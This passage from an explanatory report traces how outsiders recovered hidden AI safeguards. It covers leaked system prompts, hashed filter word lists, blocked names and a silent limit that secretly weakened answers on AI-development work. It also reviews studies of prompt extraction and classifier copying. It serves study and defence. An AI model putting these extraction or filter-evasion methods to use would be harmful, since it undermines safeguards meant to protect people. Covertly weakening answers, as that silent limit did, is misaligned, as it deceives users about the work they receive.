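Such repetition is useful evidence that the list was real. Models choose their words partly at random, so an invented list of thirty rules should have different rules in a different order in each new conversation. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, however, because a particular request might reliably produce the same invention. On the Thursday, Marvin von Hagen, also a university student, obtained a matching list from Bing Chat by a different method. A small doubt remained, because Bing Chat could search the web and might have found Liu's text, which was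 online by then.

A model may also recite a real prompt from an older product. Public archives now hold many prompts, and developers train new models on web text, so a new model may have memorized an old prompt. The best protection against both mistakes is a detail that the model could not have learned in training. The official Opus 5 prompt contains one. It states that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, and that these events happened after Claude's training data ends. If Opus 5 gave those dates with web search switched off, they would almost certainly have come from its instructions.

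Official texts allow a more direct comparison. 新智元 listed a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog among the secrets of the extracted Fable 5.1 prompt, along with a rule that Claude may reproduce songs and poems only if they date from before 1929. Both rules are in the version that Anthropic published, and Willison wrote about them openly on the same day. The overlap is good evidence that Pliny's text is genuine, but it also means that some of the "leak" was never secret.

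A match with the published tenth doesn't show that the rest of the extracted text is genuine. A forger could copy the official prompt and add anything to it, and a model could recite the real opening and then make up the rest. The model's behaviour provides some further evidence. Willison noticed that the official Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, although the Fable 5 version had. When he asked the model about this directly, without any attack, it described in detail when it would use the tool. It added that the rules came from "a different layer", one of several blocks that Anthropic adds to the core prompt depending on which features are switched on. Models can be wrong about themselves, but this account fits both the earlier official prompt and the structure of the extracted files.

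The second archive's copy of the Fable 5 prompt would add to the evidence only if its contributors had extracted it themselves rather than copying Pliny's file. Company confirmation is the strongest evidence, but it is rare. Microsoft's statement about Sydney is one example, and even a general statement that a text is genuine may not cover every line. The Sydney prompt is certainly real, as are the parts of the Fable prompts that Anthropic has published. The rest of the Fable text is probably mostly real, but nobody outside the company can confirm a particular sentence or the exact character counts.

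### The turn to publication

Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison used them to build an archive that shows every change, so outsiders can trace a safety rule from one model to the next. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt keeps the limit on drug-use guidance that Anthropic had tightened before releasing Fable 5, but lets Claude refer people to three outside websites on reducing the harm from drugs. These are the first such links in any Claude prompt on record.

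The archive also shows changes that a company might prefer to make quietly. According to an automatic summary in the archive, Anthropic dropped rules that had stopped Claude from encouraging users to keep talking to it. A long section against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence.

In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It excluded techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt, writing that they "are not cybersecurity risks" and that it did not intend to prevent them. By that standard, the headlines about hackers cracking Fable 5.1 and 5.2 describe something the company doesn't count as a security failure.

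After a scandal in May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised to publish the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Early on 14 May someone had altered Grok's prompt, and the chatbot then began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had after a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had bypassed the existing review process. The company also promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

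techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that, of the major AI companies its reporters had checked, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that had made their prompts public at the time.

The Grok affair supports publishing system prompts for a reason that has little to do with outside attackers. An employee changed the prompt, and users noticed because the chatbot behaved oddly. When a prompt is published, outsiders can check it for the cause of such behaviour, and a record of changes might deter other employees from tampering with it. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Extracting the prompt from the chatbot is one of the few ways to check, so even developers who publish their prompts have a reason to tolerate extraction.

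OWASP, writing from a security engineering perspective, similarly advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says the prompt should not contain passwords or other credentials, or determine what each user is allowed to do. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot's prompt includes a limit of $5,000 a day on a customer's transactions. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer may talk the model into an exception, whether or not the number leaks. A leak matters less if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, because customers would discover the figure anyway when they tried to exceed it.

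### What may still be worth withholding

OWASP's document is not entirely consistent on this point. It says the prompt is not a secret, yet it lists the exposure of internal rules and filtering criteria among the risks, and describes some of those rules as information that should stay confidential. The two positions are compatible if developers can move everything sensitive out of the prompt. They can do this with a password or a payment limit, but it is harder with a rule that requires the model's judgement, such as how to recognise an adult who is posing as a child's friend.

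Anthropic's official Fable 5 prompt partly discloses this kind of rule. When Claude refuses a request on child safety grounds, it must state the principle without revealing which cues it noticed or where the line is, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". Anthropic has published this instruction but not a list of the cues. The prompt also names six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may insert into a conversation when a classifier fires or another condition is met, but it explains the purpose of only one. This is enough for readers to detect that the reminders exist, but not to learn what most of them say.

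Other rules work just as well when they are public. Users sometimes pretend to be Anthropic and claim to lift Claude's restrictions. The Fable 5 prompt includes a warning to Claude that Anthropic will never send a message that loosens its restrictions. An attacker who reads this learns only that the trick is less likely to work. Developers could check whether reading each rule would help an attacker get round it. They could publish the rules where it would not, and only the few others would need protection.

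Businesses that build products on someone else's model have their own reasons to keep their prompts confidential. A retailer's prompt may contain the terms on which its chatbot can offer a refund, and a small company may not want competitors to copy months of work on its instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic said it would not try to stop leaks of its own prompts. That same month, its developer documentation still included advice for customers on reducing prompt leaks, according to a listing by Tech Dev Notes (2026). The two positions are consistent because far fewer people will attack a small customer's chatbot than a famous model.

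The commercial worry has some basis. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, the developer Jamieson O'Reilly gave its extracted prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8, then asked this version and an unmodified Opus 4.8 to make the same web page. 新智元 reported clear differences in tone, wording and layout, with the page from the prompted version closer to Fable 5's style. This single comparison, judged by eye, suggests that a copied prompt carries over a product's style. It is not evidence that the older model became more capable. The prompt also did not include Fable 5's classifiers, which run separately.

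Developers who want to hide cues would therefore do better to train them into a classifier than to write them in a prompt.

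## Cases from deployed systems: secret filters, word lists and silent limits

A chatbot can recite its system prompt because it has to read it. A filter that runs outside the model doesn't have this weakness, but if it runs on the user's own computer, the user can reverse-engineer it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public on 22 August 2022, came with such a filter. Anyone could read the filter's code, but the developers withheld the list of things it was meant to block.

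### Seventeen fingerprints

The filter checked each finished picture before the user saw it. A second model, OpenAI's CLIP, turned the picture into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP can also turn words into embeddings, and OpenAI trained it to give a picture and a fitting caption similar numbers. The filter's developers had put 17 forbidden concepts through CLIP and kept only the embeddings. If a new picture's embedding was too close to any of these 17, the filter blacked out the picture.

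Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, compared these numbers to hashes, the scrambled values that websites store in place of passwords. Nobody can run a good hash backwards to get the password, but the same input always gives the same hash, so an attacker can hash many likely words and look for a match. Security engineers call this a *dictionary attack*. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker can test 100,000 words in less than two minutes and every ordered pair of 10,000 common words in about 28 hours. The method won't find a long random key, but a developer who wants to block nudity has to use words that mean nudity, which an attacker is likely to guess.

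CLIP's numbers protect a secret even less well than an ordinary hash, because CLIP gives related words similar numbers. Someone guessing can therefore tell when a guess is close, whereas with a proper hash a near miss looks like any other miss.

Rando and colleagues searched a list of sexual and offensive words and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, with near-perfect matches for the other two. The filter also contained three "special care" concepts, all describing children, and the researchers recovered two of them exactly. If a picture resembled any of the three, the filter became stricter about the other 17. The researchers had published by 11 October, at most seven weeks after the public release.

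All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. The filter ignored violence and gore, which explained why the researchers could produce violent pictures without any tricks. The special protection for children also applied only to sexual content, so the filter did not block violent pictures of children either.

This gap mattered most to people building apps on Stable Diffusion, who might have added a filter for violence if they had known that the existing one didn't cover it. Someone had asked the developers on GitHub which concepts the filter used, but they did not point to a list. After publishing, Rando and colleagues learned that LAION, a non-profit that compiles training data for AI, had a plain list in a public repository that nothing linked to. The list confirmed their guesses, although it contained five special concepts and Stable Diffusion used three.

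Hiding the list also made the filter's mistakes hard to understand. The filter blocked 8 of 15 innocent pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, but a user who got a black square had no way to know this.

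Attackers had little need for the list. Rando and colleagues found a general way to weaken the filter that required no knowledge of the concepts, and one ordinary-looking request for sexual content got through about half the time. People running the model on their own computers could also delete the filter. Recovering the list therefore helped honest developers, who had been relying on the filter, more than it helped attackers.

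The Stable Diffusion team acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. The team said it had scrambled the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content, which is more a matter of courtesy than security. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason as valid but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. They also noted that researchers with early access to the model received the filter only three days before the public did, which left almost no time for outside testing.

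### Word lists that ship with the product

GitHub had scrambled a word list in a similar way a year earlier. Its programming assistant, Copilot, launched on 29 June 2021, according to *In Need of 'Pair' Review* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022). Later that year, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 hashed words. Copilot would not respond to input that contained these words or produce output that did. NYU's *Banned* reports that besides offensive terms the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare GitHub embarrassment.

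GitHub kept the block after researchers exposed the list of banned words, and many users never heard about the list. Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that contained words such as "gender". In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's forum, a programmer who had learned of the banned words reported the block as a bug because the behaviour was "unexpected and undocumented". Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were basic categories in their data. Another user suggested disguising the words slightly, and a later one complained that the block was still there. These programmers did not know about the safeguard until it interrupted their work.

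Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in June 2024. According to Apple, one of the underlying models runs on the device itself. Apple gave its lists stronger protection by encrypting the models' safety files, so nobody could test guesses against them without the key. In 2025 a programmer using the name BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies on GitHub. According to SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, a listing of the project, the key came from part of Apple's own software while it was running.

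The device has to decrypt Apple's files to apply them, so it must have access to the key. Encryption is much less effective here than it is against an outsider, because the customer has both the encrypted files and the key. The files lasted somewhere between 7 and 18 months before they were decrypted, but this is weak evidence of how hard they were to open, because there is no record of when anyone first tried. Apple has made no known public response.

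### Filters that users found from the outside

Users can't see the filters on a company's servers, so they have to work out what a filter does from the system's output. Users took less than a day to do this with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show a more diverse range of people when a request didn't specify race or gender, as with "firefighter". ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* quotes the company as saying that it applied the method "at a systemic level". OpenAI did not explain the method.

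The same day, a user asked for a picture of a sign without specifying its text. DALL-E 2 produced images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". OpenAI had probably added these words to the end of the request, and the model had used them as the sign's text. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that OpenAI "seems to be covertly modifying" requests.

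Words added to a request can appear in the output for the same reason a system prompt can. Users had discovered that OpenAI was adding words and had identified some of them, but they didn't have the complete list or know how often OpenAI applied it. The company was more open about the next version. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that ChatGPT rewrites requests before passing them to the image model, partly to remove the names of public figures, and that the company maintains blocklists in several categories.

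ChatGPT's block on certain personal names took far longer to become widely known. On 30 November 2024 a user posted on X that ChatGPT would not say the name "David Mayer" and ended the chat if anyone tried to make it. The user added that people had tried ciphers and riddles and that "nothing works", as quoted in NDTV's *Bug in ChatGPT is stropping chatbot from saying David Mayer*. By 3 December users and journalists had found five more names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

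A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops an answer before it reaches the user. Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented damaging claims, was probably the first name added to its list, in 2023. If so, the filter ran for at least eleven months before it drew wide attention. It visibly cut off the conversation with an error message, but few people had a reason to type those names, and anyone who did could easily have mistaken the error for an ordinary fault.

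Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. The same models still produced the names when developers used them through OpenAI's programming interface. This comparison showed that the filter was separate from the model, which users could not have learned by typing riddles into the app. Willison also noted that many of the six people whose names were blocked had complained of ChatGPT defaming them, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid lawsuits.

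OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer and called the problem a glitch. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that the company would not explain why. A commenter in *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* called this a "redactor's dilemma". OpenAI gave users good reason to think the other blocks were deliberate when it called one a mistake and left the rest in place, though users still could not tell how many names were blocked. To avoid this, a company has to refuse to comment on every name, including those it blocked by accident.

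### Fable 5's silent limit

Claude Fable 5's limit on AI development work produced no error message. It covered tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering prompts, steering the model's internal computations, or using a light form of retraining.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers would probably encounter the limit often and most never would. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would be weakening about three in ten of their answers. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

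In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic described three kinds of request that would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and promised to tell users each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post omitted a fourth kind, which appeared only in the system card, and calls the omission misleading. The passage was on page 13 of 319. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a reader quoted it 52 minutes after someone posted a link to the card.

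Anthropic had given in by late Wednesday evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. The company replaced the passage in the system card on Thursday, but the original wording had already spread widely online.

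#### The case for silence

Anthropic's main argument was that silence let it use a narrower filter. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. A silent filter may need a smaller safety margin than a visible one, whose notices show attackers which rewordings get through.

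Anthropic's experience with its visible filters supports this. The company later explained that it started with a very broad biology filter because refining it first would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". When it made the limit on AI development visible, it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported one, saying that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

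According to the essay, many automated jailbreak methods depend on a clear signal of success or failure. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method that evolves prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. Silent safeguards would give such a search little information to guide it. But the essay also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use silence against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous, if it works so well. One possible answer is that silent mistakes would do more harm there. A defender who unknowingly got a weakened answer might conclude that a program was safe and leave a serious flaw in place.

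#### The case against

The most common objection was that users could no longer trust any answer. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned AI". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development, so in effect the limit reached well beyond 0.03% of traffic.

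The essay's point about false positives is more damaging to Anthropic's argument. Users can complain about a block only if they know it happened, and complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more precise. Silence removed this feedback and would also have let the company widen the filter without anyone noticing. Anthropic defended silence by saying it produced very few false positives, but no outsider could check that claim while the filter was silent. The 0.03% estimate doesn't help, because it measures how many requests the filter affected, not how many of those were legitimate.

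Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained to his followers that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Making the limit visible did not answer these complaints, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* stressed that the restriction remained.

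Anthropic had reasons for keeping the limit. In the system card, it had said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Some critics of the silence accepted the limit. thezvi considered Anthropic's motives for it legitimate, even if partly commercial, and called only the concealment a serious mistake. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

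#### Could anyone have found it by testing?

Everything the critics knew about the limit, including its existence, purpose, methods and expected reach, came from Anthropic's own system card. Nobody is known to have identified a weakened answer from its quality. The 52 minutes on Hacker News therefore measure how quickly people read system cards and don't indicate how long a silent limit would stay hidden if the developer never mentioned it.

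Finding the limit by testing would have taken a lot of work. Suppose Fable 5 normally succeeded at a kind of task 80% of the time, and the limit reduced this to 70%. A tester would need roughly 300 attempts with the limit and 300 without it to have a good chance of telling the drop from luck. If the limit cut the success rate to 40%, a little over 20 attempts of each kind would be enough. Either way, the tester would need a version of the task that the limit didn't affect, and would have to find one without knowing where the limit began.

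The reader with the mathematics paper would not have known about the switch to Opus 4.8 without the notice, because the work was still so good. This is a small indication of how hard a hidden limit is to detect. A clumsier limit might have been easier to spot. According to Anthropic's revised system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The released version caused no increase in apparent distress, so users had one less sign to notice.

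Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how long the hidden limit would have fooled its intended targets. One predicted that Chinese developers would learn its patterns within a few hours, and that silence would mainly deceive ordinary people. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model would have nothing to compare it with. A few hours seems optimistic, but a large AI laboratory already runs thousands of the affected tasks and would encounter the limit far more often than a student would. The organisations Anthropic most wanted to slow down were therefore also the most likely to notice it. Anthropic stopped hiding the limit before anyone could settle the question.

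### On the device and on the server

| Safeguard | Where it ran | Time to uncovering | Main route | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot word list | user's computer | at most 6 months | file in the product | that it had 1,170 entries, and some of the words |
| Stable Diffusion filter | user's computer | at most 7 weeks | public code, then guessing | 15 of 17 concepts exactly |
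| Apple safety files | user's device | 7 to 18 months | decryption on the device | readable copies of the files |
| DALL-E 2 prompt additions | OpenAI's servers | same day | odd outputs | the method and a few words |
| ChatGPT name block | OpenAI's servers | probably 11 months or more | error messages | six names |
| Fable 5 development limit | Anthropic's servers | same day | system card | purpose and methods, but not which requests triggered it |

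These six cases don't suggest that filters on a user's device are found sooner than those on a server. The safeguard that testing exposed fastest, DALL-E 2's, ran on a server, and Apple's files stayed hidden longer than Stable Diffusion's. How soon people found a filter seems to have depended more on how many ran into it and how strange the result looked. The sample is biased because the table can't include filters that nobody has noticed.

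Where a filter runs affects how much people learn more clearly. If it runs on the user's device, someone with a copy of the file can make millions of guesses in private, and a single success can expose the whole list. The developer can replace the list in the next update, but the old one remains public and the same method will probably open the new one. Using a trained classifier instead would leave no list to read, though the device's owner could still test it without limit.

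When a filter runs on a server, outsiders see only the results of the requests they send. They can sometimes build a rough copy of a classifier from its answers, but they rarely know what they have missed. This hides a developer's mistakes as well as its secrets. Rando and colleagues could establish that Stable Diffusion's filter had no concept for violence because they had all 17 entries. Nobody outside OpenAI could check its list of blocked names this way. If the company had unblocked the other five names as quietly as it did David Mayer, users would have known only that the errors had stopped.

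## Controlled experiments on recovering prompts and copying classifiers

Researchers running an experiment know the secret in advance, so they can check what an extraction missed or got wrong, which people who extract secrets from real products can rarely do. The researchers also count failed attempts, which people who post leaked prompts seldom mention, and apply a fixed rule for how close a match must be to count as a success.

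### How often prompts leak

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, set the pattern for later studies. They took hidden prompts from three sources: 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and shared online, and 153 role descriptions, such as one for a food critic. They gave these prompts to 11 language models, from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and sent each model a fixed list of up to 105 questions meant to extract the prompt. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

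The researchers scored the answers by two rules. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word, while an approximate match required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order. Average success rates under the approximate rule ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 at 86%. Under the exact rule, they ranged from 43% to 74%. One version of the Vicuna model leaked 94% of its prompts by the approximate rule but 43% by the exact rule, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

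A real attacker doesn't know the hidden prompt and has to judge which answers are genuine. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small model on 16,000 answers to prompts they knew. The model learned to compare each answer with the others and estimate from their agreement how much of the prompt that answer contained. They measured its reliability by *precision*, the share of answers it labels genuine that are, and *recall*, the share of genuine answers that it finds.

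Suppose an attacker has 100 answers, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are invented. The checking model accepts 70 of them, and 63 of those are genuine. Its precision is 63/70, or 90%, and its recall is 63/80, or 79%. Now suppose the target is better defended and only 10 of the 100 answers are genuine. If the checking model makes errors at the same rates, it will accept about 8 genuine answers and 32 invented ones, and its precision will fall to 20%.

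Zhang and colleagues reported precision above 90% for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, which leaked least and had a precision of about 80%. Their method may therefore be less reliable against well-protected products, where an attacker most needs it.

They also tried the attack on Claude 3, for which a version of the real prompt was public. Extractions in several languages agreed, but all lacked the same three sentences of the published text and had one extra sentence. The researchers thought Anthropic might have changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions. If so, the extraction was more current than the official text, but they could not confirm this.

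### Success without a known text

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) reported recovering the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tested. They did not have the real prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if the model's answers were consistent, both when they repeated one kind of question and when they asked different kinds. Answers had to average at least 0.7 on a similarity score where 1 means the same content.

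Models can pass the consistency test and still be wrong about themselves. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never gave the right one however the researchers asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other companies' chatbot output.

The recovered texts were also mostly vague. Only 2% were verbatim, 29% gave specific rules and priorities, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless. Almost any modern chatbot would describe itself that way, with or without a system prompt. Some of the 41 models may not have had a system prompt, because the researchers used a programming interface, where customers normally write their own.

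There is some evidence that more consistent text is closer to the real prompt. The text recovered from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity with xAI's published prompt. In a separate test on four models with known prompts, consistency and similarity to the real prompt rose together during the conversations, with a correlation of 0.94. But when consistency in that test was between 0.70 and 0.75, just enough to count as a success, similarity was only 0.58 to 0.65. The reported 100% is better read as the share of models that produce a consistent description of their own rules. By the researchers' grading, about three in ten produced a description with a lot of detail.

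### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the four models with known prompts. A plain instruction reduced the similarity between the extracted and real prompts by 6.0% on average, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described known kinds of attack and how to respond to them reduced similarity by 18.4%. Neither figure is a share of attacks stopped. Even with the longer instruction, every model's answers still scored above 0.5 for similarity.

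Das, Amini and Wu (2025) got a very different result in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. A plain instruction cut successful extractions from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero, although it barely helped Google's smaller Gemma-2. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because for every model and set of prompts they list the same success rate for all three attacks once the instruction was in place, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

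The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different methods. Das and colleagues asked fixed questions and counted only near-copies, with a similarity of at least 0.9. Zheng and colleagues used an AI agent that could change its approach over several turns, and they gave partial credit for any resemblance, which could include a description of the prompt from a model that refuses to recite it.

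Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested a new attack that on average recovered more of the system prompt than five older attacks did. How well a defence appeared to work depended heavily on the measure used. When they added a plain instruction as a defence, the share of the prompt's key terms that the attack recovered fell by more than two-thirds, but the overall similarity between the recovered text and the original prompt fell by only about a tenth.

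| Defence and target | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, four 2025 models (Zheng and colleagues) | average similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Detailed instruction, same models (Zheng and colleagues) | average similarity | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Plain instruction, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 (Das and colleagues) | near-copies | 29–99% | 0% |
| Plain instruction, Gemma-2 (Das and colleagues) | near-copies | 68–89% | 65–75% |
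| Plain instruction, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | key terms recovered | 50% | 15% |
| Plain instruction, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | average similarity | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Measures that count shared words can give a false version of a prompt a higher score than a correct one. Li and colleagues' example is a prompt that tells an assistant to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false version, which tells the assistant to refuse to do all three, scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct version in different words scored 27. The false version contains all but one of the original's words in the right order, so it would also have passed Zhang and colleagues' 90% rule.

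Prompts in newer products are harder to recover than those in the 2023 study, whose shared ChatGPT messages had at most 256 tokens. Li and colleagues tried an older attack on 150 increasingly complex prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and it recovered less as the prompts grew. Some of the longer prompts also contained defences, so length may not be the only reason. The attack did even worse when the researchers hid the model's intermediate steps and showed only its final answer, as many agent products do. Neither obstacle rules out recovery, since Pliny has posted much longer prompts.

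### Training an imitation of a classifier

An outsider can copy a classifier by sending it many inputs, recording which ones it allows and blocks, and training a second model on those decisions. This doesn't require the classifier to output its rules as text, which it can't do.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this could take when the target was simple and its answers were detailed. One of their targets was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability *p*. For two features, the formula can be rearranged as

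ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Suppose a spam filter counts the words "free" and "winner", multiplies each count by a weight, and adds a constant *b* to get a score. The filter reports its exact confidence, which an outsider can convert back into the score. If a message with neither word scores −2, then *b* is −2. If a message with only one "free" scores 1, the weight of "free" is 3, and if a message with only one "winner" scores −1, the weight of "winner" is 1. After these three messages, the outsider can predict the filter's answer to any message. With *d* features, the method needs *d* + 1 queries.

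Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, then copied them using only queries. The copies took from 650 queries over 70 seconds to 4,013 queries over 35 minutes, and each matched its original on every input tested. This method doesn't work on modern safety classifiers, because they have far more parameters and most products report only whether they blocked something.

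Even so, attackers can recover parts of a large model exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also confirmed the internal width of both models, which OpenAI had not disclosed, but the rest of each model stayed secret. The attack worked because the programming interface returned numerical scores along with the text. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

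Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a copy that does well on a particular kind of input and one that matches the original on every input. This difference matters a great deal for safety filters. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 10,000 ordinary requests. A copy that blocks nothing agrees with it 99% of the time. A copy that blocks only the 90 plainly harmful requests and misses the 10 borderline ones agrees 99.9% of the time, but it is wrong about every blocked request that could show where the boundary lies. People trying to get past the filter care most about those requests, and ordinary traffic contains few of them.

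Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this by also testing their copies on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. That works for a table of numbers but not for language, because nearly all random strings of words are nonsense. A good test of a copied text filter would need many pairs of similar requests, one allowed and one blocked.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, reported imitating the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in access fees. They trained and tested the imitation on the same two collections of attack prompts, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of requests. An attacker also can't tell from the imitation how the safeguard is built, because a refusal looks much the same whether it comes from a separate classifier or from the model's own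 training. In the image experiments, pictures made to fool one model also fooled others, so an imperfect copy may still be useful to an attacker.

### What outsiders can learn without a copy

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) looked for faults in four commercial moderation services but did not try to copy them. Other companies use these services to label text as safe or unsafe. One is from OpenAI, one is from Clarifai, and two are from Google (Perspective and Cloud Natural Language). They sent the services online comments that mentioned people of different genders, ethnic groups, disabilities and sexual orientations, along with 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

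They first compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups. All four had their largest gaps on sexual orientation, and OpenAI's gaps were the widest overall. Cloud Natural Language's gaps were close to those of a baseline that labelled comments at random. These small gaps overstate how well it performed, because it also flagged more comments than the other services, partly under labels that have little to do with safety.

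They then had a language model reword each comment while keeping its meaning. After rewording, OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had called unsafe, and Perspective and Clarifai also changed their verdict on most such comments. Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and found that rewording had made 16 of them harmless, far too few to explain the changed verdicts.

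Two researchers with ordinary access found faults that the services' customers would want to know about, without learning any internal rules. But they could not explain the faults. The services return a score, and the customer decides how high it must be to count as unsafe, so some of the faults may depend on that threshold. The researchers used 0.5 for all four services. When they tried 0.7, some of the gaps shrank and others grew.

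### What defences cost

Limiting queries does little to protect a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per model, but by their own test the first attempt succeeded for 85% of models. Limits protect a classifier better. At 100 queries a day, the largest of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks would have taken 40 days instead of 35 minutes, although an attacker with ten accounts could have finished in just over four days. The same limit would be a serious nuisance to a business that sends thousands of legitimate requests a day.

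Developers can also make each answer less informative, for example by returning labels without confidence values. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. Hiding the values also hurts customers who need them to set their own thresholds, as users of the moderation services do.

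Another approach is to look for suspicious queries. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that Tramèr and colleagues' random inputs looked nothing like real ones, so a service could spot the attack after a few dozen queries. They added that the attack would need more queries as the number of features grew, and text or images can have hundreds of thousands. They argued this without testing it. Someone who sends realistic requests would be much harder to notice.

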